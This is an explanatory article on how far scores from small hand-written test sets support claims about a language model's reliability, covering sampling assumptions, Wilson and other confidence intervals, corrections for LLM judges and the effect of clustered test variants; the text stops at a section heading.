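# What small hand-written test sets can show about language-model reliability

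## The inference from a test score to a claim about reliability

A large language model is a computer program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Companies build these models into products that answer patients' questions, review contracts or write software, and they need some idea of how often a product will be wrong before they release it. To find out, someone usually writes a few dozen or a few hundred inputs, runs the model on them, judges the answers and reports the share that are correct.

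Each test item, or *case*, consists of an input to the model and a rule for judging the answer. A *hand-built case set* is a collection of cases that people wrote or picked on purpose rather than drew at random from real use. Some are private checklists that a developer keeps for its own product. Others are benchmarks, which are published sets on which anyone can compare models. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance for the developers, deployers and outside evaluators who run automated tests of this kind. According to its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

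Suppose a company has an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and its staff write 300 test cases for it. One case has the input "I'm on warfarin, can I take ibuprofen for my back?" and a rule that counts an answer as right if it warns of bleeding and sends the person to a doctor or pharmacist. The assistant gets 291 of the 300 cases right, and the company reports that it is "97% reliable".

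That phrase refers to the whole *population of use*, not just the 300 cases. The population of use is all the inputs the model will receive in the use in question, each counted as often as it occurs. Here these are the questions people will ask the assistant after its release, including misspelt ones, ones that leave out the dose, and ones about a drug that came out last month. A *rate claim* states how often the model succeeds or fails in that population. An *existence claim*, which needs much less evidence, states only that the model can fail, or can succeed, in a certain way at least once. If the warfarin question is among the nine failures, that one answer proves that the assistant can miss a dangerous combination of drugs, whatever happened on the other 299.

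The word "reliable" is used in different senses. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reserve it for a model that always, or nearly always, answers clear, unambiguous questions of a given type correctly. By that standard, an assistant that gets three in a hundred medicine questions wrong is not reliable, and calling it "97% reliable" only states its success rate.

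### Why the sets are small

Expert time is the main reason. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, observe that the large benchmarks of earlier years, with thousands of items, mostly pose fairly simple tasks that many models have largely mastered. Companies with their own products, and researchers who study the most advanced models, increasingly want specialised tasks with very good labels (a label is the answer that the scorer treats as correct). Such labels cost a lot. For CUAD, a set of 510 contracts, law students marked up the documents and experienced attorneys reviewed the work, at an estimated total of about $2 million, or almost $4,000 a contract. The sizes that Bowyer and colleagues list run from 15 cases to about 500:

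| Set | What it contains | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | competition mathematics problems | 15 |
| LangChain tool use | questions that test the use of software tools | 20 |
| MLE-bench | machine-learning contests from the site Kaggle | 75 |
| FrontierMath | problems made with over 60 expert mathematicians | about 300 |
| SWE-bench Verified | programming tasks | 500 |
| CUAD | contracts with legal annotations | 510 |

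Even these totals overstate how much evidence some of the sets provide on individual topics. FrontierMath's problems fall into 23 categories, a few of which have fewer than three problems, so a score for one branch of mathematics may be based on two problems.

The other reason is that somebody has to check the labels, and this matters more as models become more reliable. Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions in subsets of fifteen older benchmarks on which models already scored well. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. In reading-comprehension sets, they found problems with up to 30% of the items. Of 300 school-level word problems from a benchmark called SVAMP, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to three more. These counts are minimums, since the method cannot catch a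 bad question if all the models agree with the answer key.

If 30 of 300 items were faulty, they would outnumber the nine failures in the medicine example by more than three to one, and nobody could tell whether those failures were the assistant's mistakes or the staff's. Bad questions would not necessarily explain all nine, though. Vendrow and colleagues found that the leading models of January 2025 failed some elementary problems even on the cleaned test sets, and that faulty labels had been hiding these failures. A small set that experts have checked line by line can therefore be more useful than a large unchecked one.

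### The argument in five premises

Nothing in the arithmetic takes the company from 291 out of 300 to a statement about its users. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from the theory of psychological testing to give the missing step a general form:

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

*M* is the measurement, *A* a set of assumptions and *I* the inference that somebody wants to draw. Only *M* and *A* together yield *I*. In the simplest case *M* is the average error on the test set,

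R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

where *f* is the model, *n* the number of cases, *xᵢ* an input, *yᵢ* the right answer, and ℓ equals 0 for a correct reply and 1 for a wrong one. For the medicine assistant this comes to 9/300, or 0.03. The inference *I* concerns the expected error, the average that the model would show over endlessly many new cases from the same source.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the average error is a valid measure of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. All three are hard to meet with hand-built sets. If a team keeps rewriting the assistant's instructions until the nine failures go away, the model is no longer independent of the test data, and its next score, perhaps 300 out of 300, is no longer evidence about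 questions the team has not seen. The staff also wrote the questions themselves rather than drawing them from a distribution.

For a claim about reliability in use, these conditions need some additions. Spelled out for the example, the argument runs as follows.

*Observation:* The assistant answered 291 of 300 written cases correctly.

The first premise is that the test cases represent the questions the model receives in use. If they do not, 97% is the success rate for a mix of questions that occurs only in the test.

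The second premise is that the test set has enough questions. With too few, a different but equally good set could have produced a noticeably different score.

The third premise is that the cases are independent of one another. If the 300 cases are 30 situations in ten wordings each, they may hold little more information than 30 cases would, and any margin of error calculated for 300 independent cases is too narrow.

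The fourth premise is that the failures that matter could appear among the test cases. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, a random set of 300 questions has only a 3% chance of producing at least one.

The fifth premise is that the test cases are as hard as real ones and the scoring rule measures what matters. The score is too high if the staff write clearer questions than patients do, or if they mark an answer right for naming the correct drug when the dose is wrong.

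*Conclusion:* The assistant will answer about 97% of its users' questions correctly.

The premises can fail separately. A company could write 100,000 cases, which is more than enough, and still leave out every question about children. If it instead drew 300 questions at random from real conversations, it would satisfy the premises about representation, independence and difficulty, but learn almost nothing about an error that affects one user in 10,000. Adding more cases of the same kind fixes only some of these faults. Statisticians make a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's expected score on exactly the cases in the set, and generalized accuracy, which is its expected score on the wider population the cases are supposed to come from. The company's phrase refers to generalized accuracy.

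The requirement that scoring reward what matters goes beyond statistics. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a benchmark that policymakers might use to choose a weather-forecasting model. They argue that its scores justify such a choice only if the scoring reflects the consequences of the decisions people will base on the forecasts. On a test about medicines, a model that gives the wrong colour for a tablet in nine answers could score 97%, and so could one that doubles a child's dose in nine answers, although the dosing errors are far more dangerous.

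Premise 1 has the longest history of criticism. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the world, but its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. The paper disputes the claim that a finite set can measure something as vague as "language understanding". This objection has less force against the medicine company, which claims far less and has a more clearly defined task, but it still applies to whatever the staff did not think of.

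### How published benchmarks fare

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the limits of benchmarking, and warns that people increasingly rely on benchmarks for assurances of safety. *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), is the best source of numbers on what benchmark makers do. It studies *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

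The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 445 through keyword searches, a first screening by a language model and a final selection by hand. Each of the 445 introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. The most common source of material was new handcrafted items, which 43.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part.

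The results show how benchmark makers chose their cases, which affects whether a score applies beyond those cases. Of the 445 benchmarks, 39.3% (about 175) used convenience samples, meaning data that happened to be within easy reach; 12.3% relied on them entirely and 27.0% in part. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 7.0% drew all their items that way. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of unrepresentative cases with AIME, a school competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to handle on paper, so a good score would not predict how a model copes with larger ones.

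Only 16.0% of the benchmarks included an estimate of uncertainty or a statistical test for comparing models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only about half (53.4%) gave evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

Despite these figures, the published scores could still be right. A convenience sample can be representative by luck, and a score without an error bar may be close to the truth, but readers have no way to tell. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain because they depend on expert judgement. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it would not include a company's private set of medicine questions. It would be surprising, though, if internal test sets that no outsider reads were made more carefully.

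Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose cases that represent the task, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have seen the cases in training, report uncertainty, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test measures what it should. The advice on choosing representative cases may be the most useful for the medicine company, because it doesn't require a bigger budget. According to the review, a smaller, well-designed set can have higher validity than a larger one.

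### Rankings and levels

Some researchers doubt that a benchmark score means much as a number, however carefully the benchmark was made. The best-known case for this view comes from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He gives his reasons in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He is also the subject of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

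For decades, researchers broke statistical rules by tuning their models against the same public test sets, yet the field made progress. Hardt's explanation is that the models' rankings held up. Image-recognition models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. The ranking was also the same when researchers trained the main models of the period from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Accuracy figures, however, failed to carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

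If that is right, the medicine company's claim of "97% reliable" is poorly supported. The figure gives one model's absolute score rather than its rank among models, and the absolute score is the part of a benchmark result that transfers least well to other settings.

Recent work on language models supports the distinction. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on real requests from scientists, three models served as judges of 1,602 runs. They ranked the runs in nearly the same order (a coefficient of agreement of 0.955, where 1 is perfect), but their average scores differed by a full point. Two of the judges scored two of the nine models at or above the rubric's mark of 8, while the third scored none that high. If a company had required an 8 for release, the choice of judge would have determined whether any model passed. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what buyers pay for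 more capable models, leaving out six suspect benchmarks of ten hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998) but halved the estimate of how steeply price rises with capability.

It is less clear whether rankings can be trusted. Hardt sees a problem for language models, because nobody outside the developer knows how much test-like material a model was trained on, and a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more of it. When many tasks are combined into one ranking, adding a few poor models can also change the order at the top. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings from safety benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. Rankings from capability benchmarks often agreed as closely between different skills, such as knowledge and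 reasoning, as within a single skill. One popular test of social bias ranked the models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. Low agreement does not necessarily make a benchmark invalid, since two tests may define safety differently and both be reasonable. But it does mean we can't assume that Hardt's finding from image recognition holds for safety tests.

His argument still allows some claims about levels. The accuracy figures that failed to replicate were measured on one dataset and expected to hold on another. If the company had drawn its 300 questions at random from its users' actual questions and scored the answers correctly, 97% would be a fair estimate for that use, within sampling error. But its staff wrote the questions, so the company needs some other reason to believe that they resemble the ones its users will ask.

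## How precise a score from a few hundred cases is

Suppose the company had drawn its 300 questions independently and at random from real use. Luck would still affect the score. Another 300 questions from the same users might include more or fewer of the ones the assistant gets wrong, so it could get 287 right, or 295. How far luck alone could put the 97% score from the truth depends mainly on the number of cases, but also on what the company wants the score to estimate.

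### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, the expected score on the test set itself, from generalized accuracy, the expected score on the wider population of cases, because the two need different margins of error. Even the medicine assistant's benchmark accuracy may not be 97%, since a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

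An interval for generalized accuracy has to allow for more luck. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an earlier proposal from the AI company Anthropic, shows why. Let *xᵢ* be the chance that the assistant gets question *i* right. If it answers each of *n* questions once, the variance of its score (the average squared distance from the expected score) is

Var(score) = [Var(*x*) + E(*x*(1 − *x*))] / *n*

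Var(*x*) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and so how much the score depends on which ones the company drew. E(*x*(1 − *x*)) measures the randomness in the answers to a single question, averaged over questions. The company needs both terms to say something about its users' questions in general, but it can ignore Var(*x*) if it cares only about these 300 questions.

Suppose one assistant is erratic, with a 97% chance of getting any question right, and another is consistent, always getting the same 97% of users' questions right and the other 3% wrong. If the consistent assistant scores 291 out of 300, it will score 291 every time it takes the test, so the company knows its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 300 questions might include five that it can't answer, or fourteen. The erratic assistant's score varies only because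 its answers vary, so running the same 300 questions ten times would give a much more precise estimate of its accuracy.

Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes, but with one run per question, the company doesn't need to know where. The two terms in the formula always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the generalized accuracy, so the uncertainty about μ is the same wherever the assistant falls.

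Repeated runs reduce only the variance that comes from randomness in the answers. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the score's variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, just to get steadier scores. If the questions in his example are true-or-false, a temperature of zero removes the randomness in the answers but triples Var(*x*), the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce that variance.

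Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared plain averages with *generalized linear mixed models*. These regression models estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as draws from a wider population. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the methods gave similar accuracies on GPQA-Diamond but intervals of different widths. The usual calculation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*n*, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed models narrowed them further. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized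 accuracy.

Mixed models can also show where the uncertainty comes from. Language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and one on spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, they were more consistent across runs of the same question than on the argument task, but their performance varied more between questions. A test-maker would therefore do better to add table questions than to repeat the existing ones.

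The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. The medicine company would gain little from the method because it has only one assistant and one answer per question, and it can't tell from a single right or wrong answer whether the question was hard or the assistant was unlucky. The company can still calculate an ordinary interval for generalized accuracy.

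### From a score to a margin of error

Let θ be the assistant's true generalized accuracy. Each answer scores 1 with probability θ and 0 with probability 1 − θ, so its expected score is θ and its variance is

θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ)

Variances of independent scores add, so the number of right answers out of *n* has variance *n*θ(1 − θ). Dividing the count by *n* to get a proportion divides the variance by *n*², which leaves θ(1 − θ)/*n*. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a score and the truth. Nobody knows θ, so the usual practice is to put the observed proportion θ̂ in its place:

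SE = √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/*n*) = √(0.97 × 0.03/300) ≈ 0.0098

The score is therefore typically about one percentage point off. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, and about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. That gives the *normal interval*:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × SE = 0.97 ± 0.019

or 95.1% to 98.9%. A range of this sort is a 95% *confidence interval*: if many teams each drew 300 questions and did the same calculation, about 95% of their ranges should contain the true accuracy. The share that really do is the method's *interval coverage*. A method that claims 95% and delivers 80% gives people false confidence.

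The normal interval is less reliable at high scores because it uses the standard error for 97% at every other value too. It includes 98.9%, although an assistant with that true accuracy would make nine or more mistakes in 300 cases less than one time in a hundred. It also leaves out 94.5%, even though the observed score is only 1.9 standard errors from that value when the standard error is calculated for 94.5%.

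In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson published an interval that avoids this. It keeps every value of θ for which

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ *z*√(θ(1 − θ)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

so each candidate value brings its own standard error. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[θ̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± (*z*/2*n*)√(4*n*θ̂(1 − θ̂) + *z*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 291 out of 300 the centre is 96.4%, a little below the score, and the interval runs from 94.4% to 98.4%.

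The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end is the accuracy at which the assistant would have a 2.5% chance of getting 291 or more right, and its upper end is the accuracy that would give it a 2.5% chance of getting 291 or fewer right. Intervals built this way are guaranteed to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but they are usually wider than they need to be.

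A Bayesian analysis starts with a belief about θ and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the updated belief after *s* right answers out of *n* is a Beta distribution:

θ | data ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) = Beta(292, 10)

Cutting 2.5% off each end leaves a range that contains θ with 95% probability, given that starting belief. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't mean this, though many people think it does.

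| Method | 95% interval for accuracy | Corresponding failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.1–98.9% | 1.1–4.9% |
| Wilson | 94.4–98.4% | 1.6–5.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 94.4–98.6% | 1.4–5.6% |
| Beta posterior | 94.4–98.4% | 1.6–5.6% |

The failure rates matter more to patients than the accuracy figures, which look close together. The top of the Wilson range for failures is three and a half times the bottom. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a week, it may give anywhere from 160 to 560 wrong answers.

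### How the interval changes with the number of cases

| Score | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Failure rate (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 30 | 90.2–103.1% | 83.3–99.4% | 0.6–16.7% |
| 97 of 100 | 93.7–100.3% | 91.5–99.0% | 1.0–8.5% |
| 291 of 300 | 95.1–98.9% | 94.4–98.4% | 1.6–5.6% |
| 970 of 1,000 | 95.9–98.1% | 95.7–97.9% | 2.1–4.3% |
| 2,910 of 3,000 | 96.4–97.6% | 96.3–97.6% | 2.4–3.7% |

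The margin of error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. Going from 300 cases to 3,000 narrows the Wilson interval from 4.0 percentage points to 1.2. The company would need about 1,100 cases to get the normal margin down to one point either side, and about 4,500 to get it down to half a point. Few companies would pay what experts charge to check that many labels.

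Scores for individual topics are much less precise than the overall score. If 30 of the 300 questions are about children and the assistant gets 29 of them right, the top row of the table applies, and its failure rate on children's questions could still be one in six. Bowyer and colleagues point out that subtasks shouldn't be treated as large samples just because the whole benchmark is large.

In the first two rows the normal interval goes above 100%, which is impossible. This happens whenever a set of 14 or more cases has one, two or three failures. With no failures at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, as if the test had proved the model perfect. (The Wilson interval keeps a sensible width, and a simple bound exists for that situation.)

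### Where the normal interval breaks down

Miller recommended the normal interval for language-model tests in November 2024. He also proposed that developers print the number of questions and the standard error next to every score, and he gave formulas for clustered questions and for comparing models. He relied on the central limit theorem, which he said applies when there are many questions.

Bowyer and colleagues replied that many tests no longer have enough cases. To simulate tests with known true accuracies, they drew 100 accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, with 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases. This made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated the process five times. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy.

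At 100 cases, the 95% normal interval contained the true value in only 92.5% of tests. The bootstrap, a popular method that redraws cases from the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in small sets, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The normal method also failed on real data. On the 20 questions of LangChain's tool-use test, it gave some models intervals that extended beyond the possible range of scores and others intervals of zero width.

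The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible accuracies, and the normal interval does far worse for very good models. Exact binomial calculation shows that for an assistant whose true accuracy is 97%, the 95% normal interval contains the true value about 80% of the time with 100 cases, and only about 60% of the time with 30. Coverage is so low with 30 cases because the assistant has a 40% chance of getting them all right, and then the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, which excludes the true 97%.

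With 300 cases the problem nearly disappears. At a true accuracy of 97%, the normal interval contains the true value in 93.8% of draws and Wilson's in 94.1%. But the normal interval lies entirely above the true value in 5.2% of draws, compared with 2.0% for Wilson's, so it is more likely to overstate the assistant's accuracy. A company that has to convince a regulator should prefer Wilson's, which more often errs by understating accuracy.

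Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian one for a single model's accuracy on independent questions. Their main simulation may favour the Bayesian method, because it draws true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, so they also tested other distributions. When the true accuracies clustered in a narrow range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, but the problem faded as cases were added. Bowyer and colleagues don't say how many cases would make the normal interval safe, and they see no need to, since the alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large sets.

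A larger set of simulations supports using the Wilson interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a free software package that picks statistical methods for small tests. To choose its defaults, Arawjo tested intervals on simulated right-or-wrong results with twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, giving extra weight to the extremes.

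| Number of cases | Interval coverage, normal | Interval coverage, Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% |

In the worst combination of pass rate and test size, the normal interval contained the true pass rate only 16.6% of the time, while the Wilson interval's coverage never fell below 90.8%. The bootstrap did about as badly as the normal interval, with coverage of 69.4% at 15 cases and 91.4% at 100. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark's score as the truth. The Wilson interval contained that score 95.8% of the time overall, compared with 90.6% for the normal interval. His software uses the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores at every size and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

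### When a language model marks the answers

These intervals are valid only if the marks are correct. Many developers save time by having a second language model, known as a judge, mark the answers. The score is then the share of answers that the judge marks as right, which may differ from the share that are right if the judge makes mistakes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates. Its *sensitivity*, *q*₁, is the share of right answers that it marks right. Its *specificity*, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. The share of answers it approves is then

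*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

and rearranging this gives the true accuracy:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose the medicine company's judge approves 291 of 300 answers. If it never rejects a right answer but misses half the wrong ones, the assistant made 18 mistakes and its accuracy on the set is 94%, below the Wilson interval. If the judge instead catches every wrong answer but rejects 2% of right ones, about six of its nine rejections are wrong and the accuracy is close to 99%, above the interval. Both judges agree with a careful human marker on at least 97% of answers, so when failures are rare, even a judge that is almost always right can halve or double the apparent failure rate.

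To correct the score, the company needs to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀ from cases that both people and the judge have marked, and these estimates add further uncertainty. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. This happens because the formula's denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, approaches zero as the judge's marks approach guesswork. Fiedler asks researchers to report *q*₀ and *q*₁, and to state whether an interval reflects the choice of test cases, the choice of human-marked cases, repeated runs of the judge or some combination.

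Arawjo uses a different correction, *prediction-powered inference*, that doesn't require anyone to know what kind of mistakes the judge makes. For an average score, its basic form is

corrected score = (judge's average over all cases) + (average of human mark − judge's mark over a random subset)

The human-marked subset shows the judge's average error, and the interval widens to allow for the uncertainty in correcting for it. In practice, the method also gives the judge's marks less weight when they predict the human marks poorly.

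Researchers often skip the correction if the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo shows how this can produce a false finding, using 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Six language models marked the essays, and he averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, the averages agreed with two trained human raters at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference in quality between topics (*p* = 0.00019). But people had also marked all 860 essays, and their marks showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. With the correction, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of which essays to use as the human-marked subset, the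 false finding reappeared in only 5%.

This example compares groups, whereas the medicine company has a single score, but a judge's bias affects a single score at least as directly. Arawjo advises marking a random subset by hand whatever the agreement looks like, with 30 cases as a target and 15 as the minimum. The developer must not use those cases to tune the judge. The gain from the judge's other marks depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its marks and the human ones. The equivalent number of human-marked cases is

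*N*_eff = *N*_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − *N*_lab/*N*)]

where *N*_lab is the number that people marked and *N* the total. With 30 human-marked cases out of 300, and a ρ² of 0.4, which Arawjo considers the least worth aiming for, this comes to 47. The company would have the precision of a test with about 47 cases, not 300, and a score of 97% would have an interval of roughly 88% to 99%.

The problem is worse when failures are rare. If nine of the 300 answers are wrong, a random 30 will include about one of them on average, and there's a 38% chance of including none. With none, the company would learn nothing about how often the judge misses a mistake. The judge might also agree with people on all 30, and the evalstats software would then treat it as perfect. For such cases Arawjo suggests adding two made-up disagreements, one in each direction, so that the calculation allows for some error. With only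 300 answers, it is better for qualified people to mark them all. Arawjo recommends judges mainly for datasets too large or expensive to mark by hand.

### Errors that more cases do not reduce

A confidence interval measures only sampling error. Its formula uses only the number of right answers and the total number of cases, so the result doesn't reflect how anyone chose the cases. A model that passes 430 of 500 questions has a margin of about three percentage points either side, whether the questions came from real users or one person made them up. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, says the statistical questions logically come after the question of whether a score carries over to other wordings, formats and conditions of use.

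An ordinary confidence interval also leaves out error from choices about how to run the test, such as the wording of the instructions, the temperature and the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much results depend on these choices. In a safety test with 141 items and three judges, disagreements between judges over particular items accounted for 44% of the total variance, and the wording for only 4%. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time, against 93% for intervals that allowed for these choices. When models rated political ideology on a scale, the corresponding figures were 49% and 93%. Adding cases makes ordinary intervals less reliable, because they narrow while the error from using one judge or one wording stays the same size.

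A biased choice of cases has the same effect. Suppose the staff's questions are clearer than real ones, so the assistant gets 97% of questions like theirs right but only 92% of its users' questions. With 30 cases, the Wilson interval is 83.3% to 99.4%, which still contains 92%. With 300 cases, the interval no longer contains 92%, and with 3,000 its lower end is more than four points above 92%.

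## Why repeats and variants do not count as new cases

The interval of 94.4% to 98.4% for the medicine assistant assumes that its 300 answers are independent. They aren't if the 300 cases are 30 situations in ten wordings each. One version of the warfarin question uses ibuprofen's brand name, another adds that the patient is 70, and another misspells both drugs. An assistant will probably get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, depending on whether it can recognize the danger, so after two or three of these answers the company learns little from the rest.

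A *cluster* is a group of responses that tend to succeed or fail together. Test-makers create clusters when they run a case several times, reword it, fill a template with different names, or ask several questions about one document. All of these take little extra work, because an expert has to work out the right answer only once.

### How much a cluster is worth

The *intraclass correlation*, *r*, measures how alike the responses within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

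*r* = Var(between) / [Var(between) + Var(within)]

*r* is 1 if the assistant gets all ten wordings of a situation right or all ten wrong, and 0 if two wordings of one situation are no more likely to share a result than two unrelated questions.

Take *m* responses from one cluster, each with variance σ², where any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum consists of *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

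Var(average) = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

If the responses were independent, the variance would be σ²/*m*, so clustering multiplies it by the factor in square brackets. The survey statistician Leslie Kish described this factor, the *design effect*, in the 1960s, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to tests of language models. A confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes it about 22% wider. If the clusters differ in size, their average size is a reasonable value for *m*.

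Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information:

*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

For the medicine company's 30 situations in ten wordings, a score of 97% would then mean the following.

| Correlation *r* | Design effect | Effective sample size | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 94.4–98.4% |
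| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 93.0–98.7% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 81 | 90.7–99.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 88.5–99.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 33 | 84.7–99.5% |

These intervals are approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the design effect corrects a variance, so putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent right-or-wrong results is only a rough method. A beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate, is more exact.

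The company can estimate *r* from how the nine failures are spread across situations, but not from the score, which is 97% however they are spread. If all nine are on wordings of the warfarin question, *r* is 0.89, and the 300 answers are worth about 33 independent ones. If they fall in nine different situations, the estimate of *r* is slightly below zero, and there's no sign that the answers are worth fewer than 300 independent ones.

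Miller recommends a standard error that makes this correction directly from the results:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (*s*_{i,c} − *s̄*)(*s*_{j,c} − *s̄*)]

where *s*_{i,c} is the score of response *i* in cluster *c* and *s̄* is the average score. The added term runs over pairs of responses from the same cluster. A pair increases the standard error if both scores are above average or both below, and reduces it otherwise. With all nine failures in the warfarin situation, the standard error comes to 2.9 percentage points, three times the ordinary figure.

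More wordings can't make up for too few situations. As *m* grows, the effective sample size of one cluster approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, no situation is ever worth more than two independent cases, so the company's 30 situations have a ceiling of 60. Ten wordings each already bring it to 55. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how many votes it takes to show that people prefer one model to another, solves the equation for the number of responses needed to match *n*₀ independent ones:

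*n* = *n*₀(1 − *r*) / (1 − *n*₀*r*)

If all the responses come from a single cluster and their correlation is only 0.1, it takes nine responses to match five independent ones and 81 to match nine, and no number of responses can match ten.

### How strong the correlation is in practice

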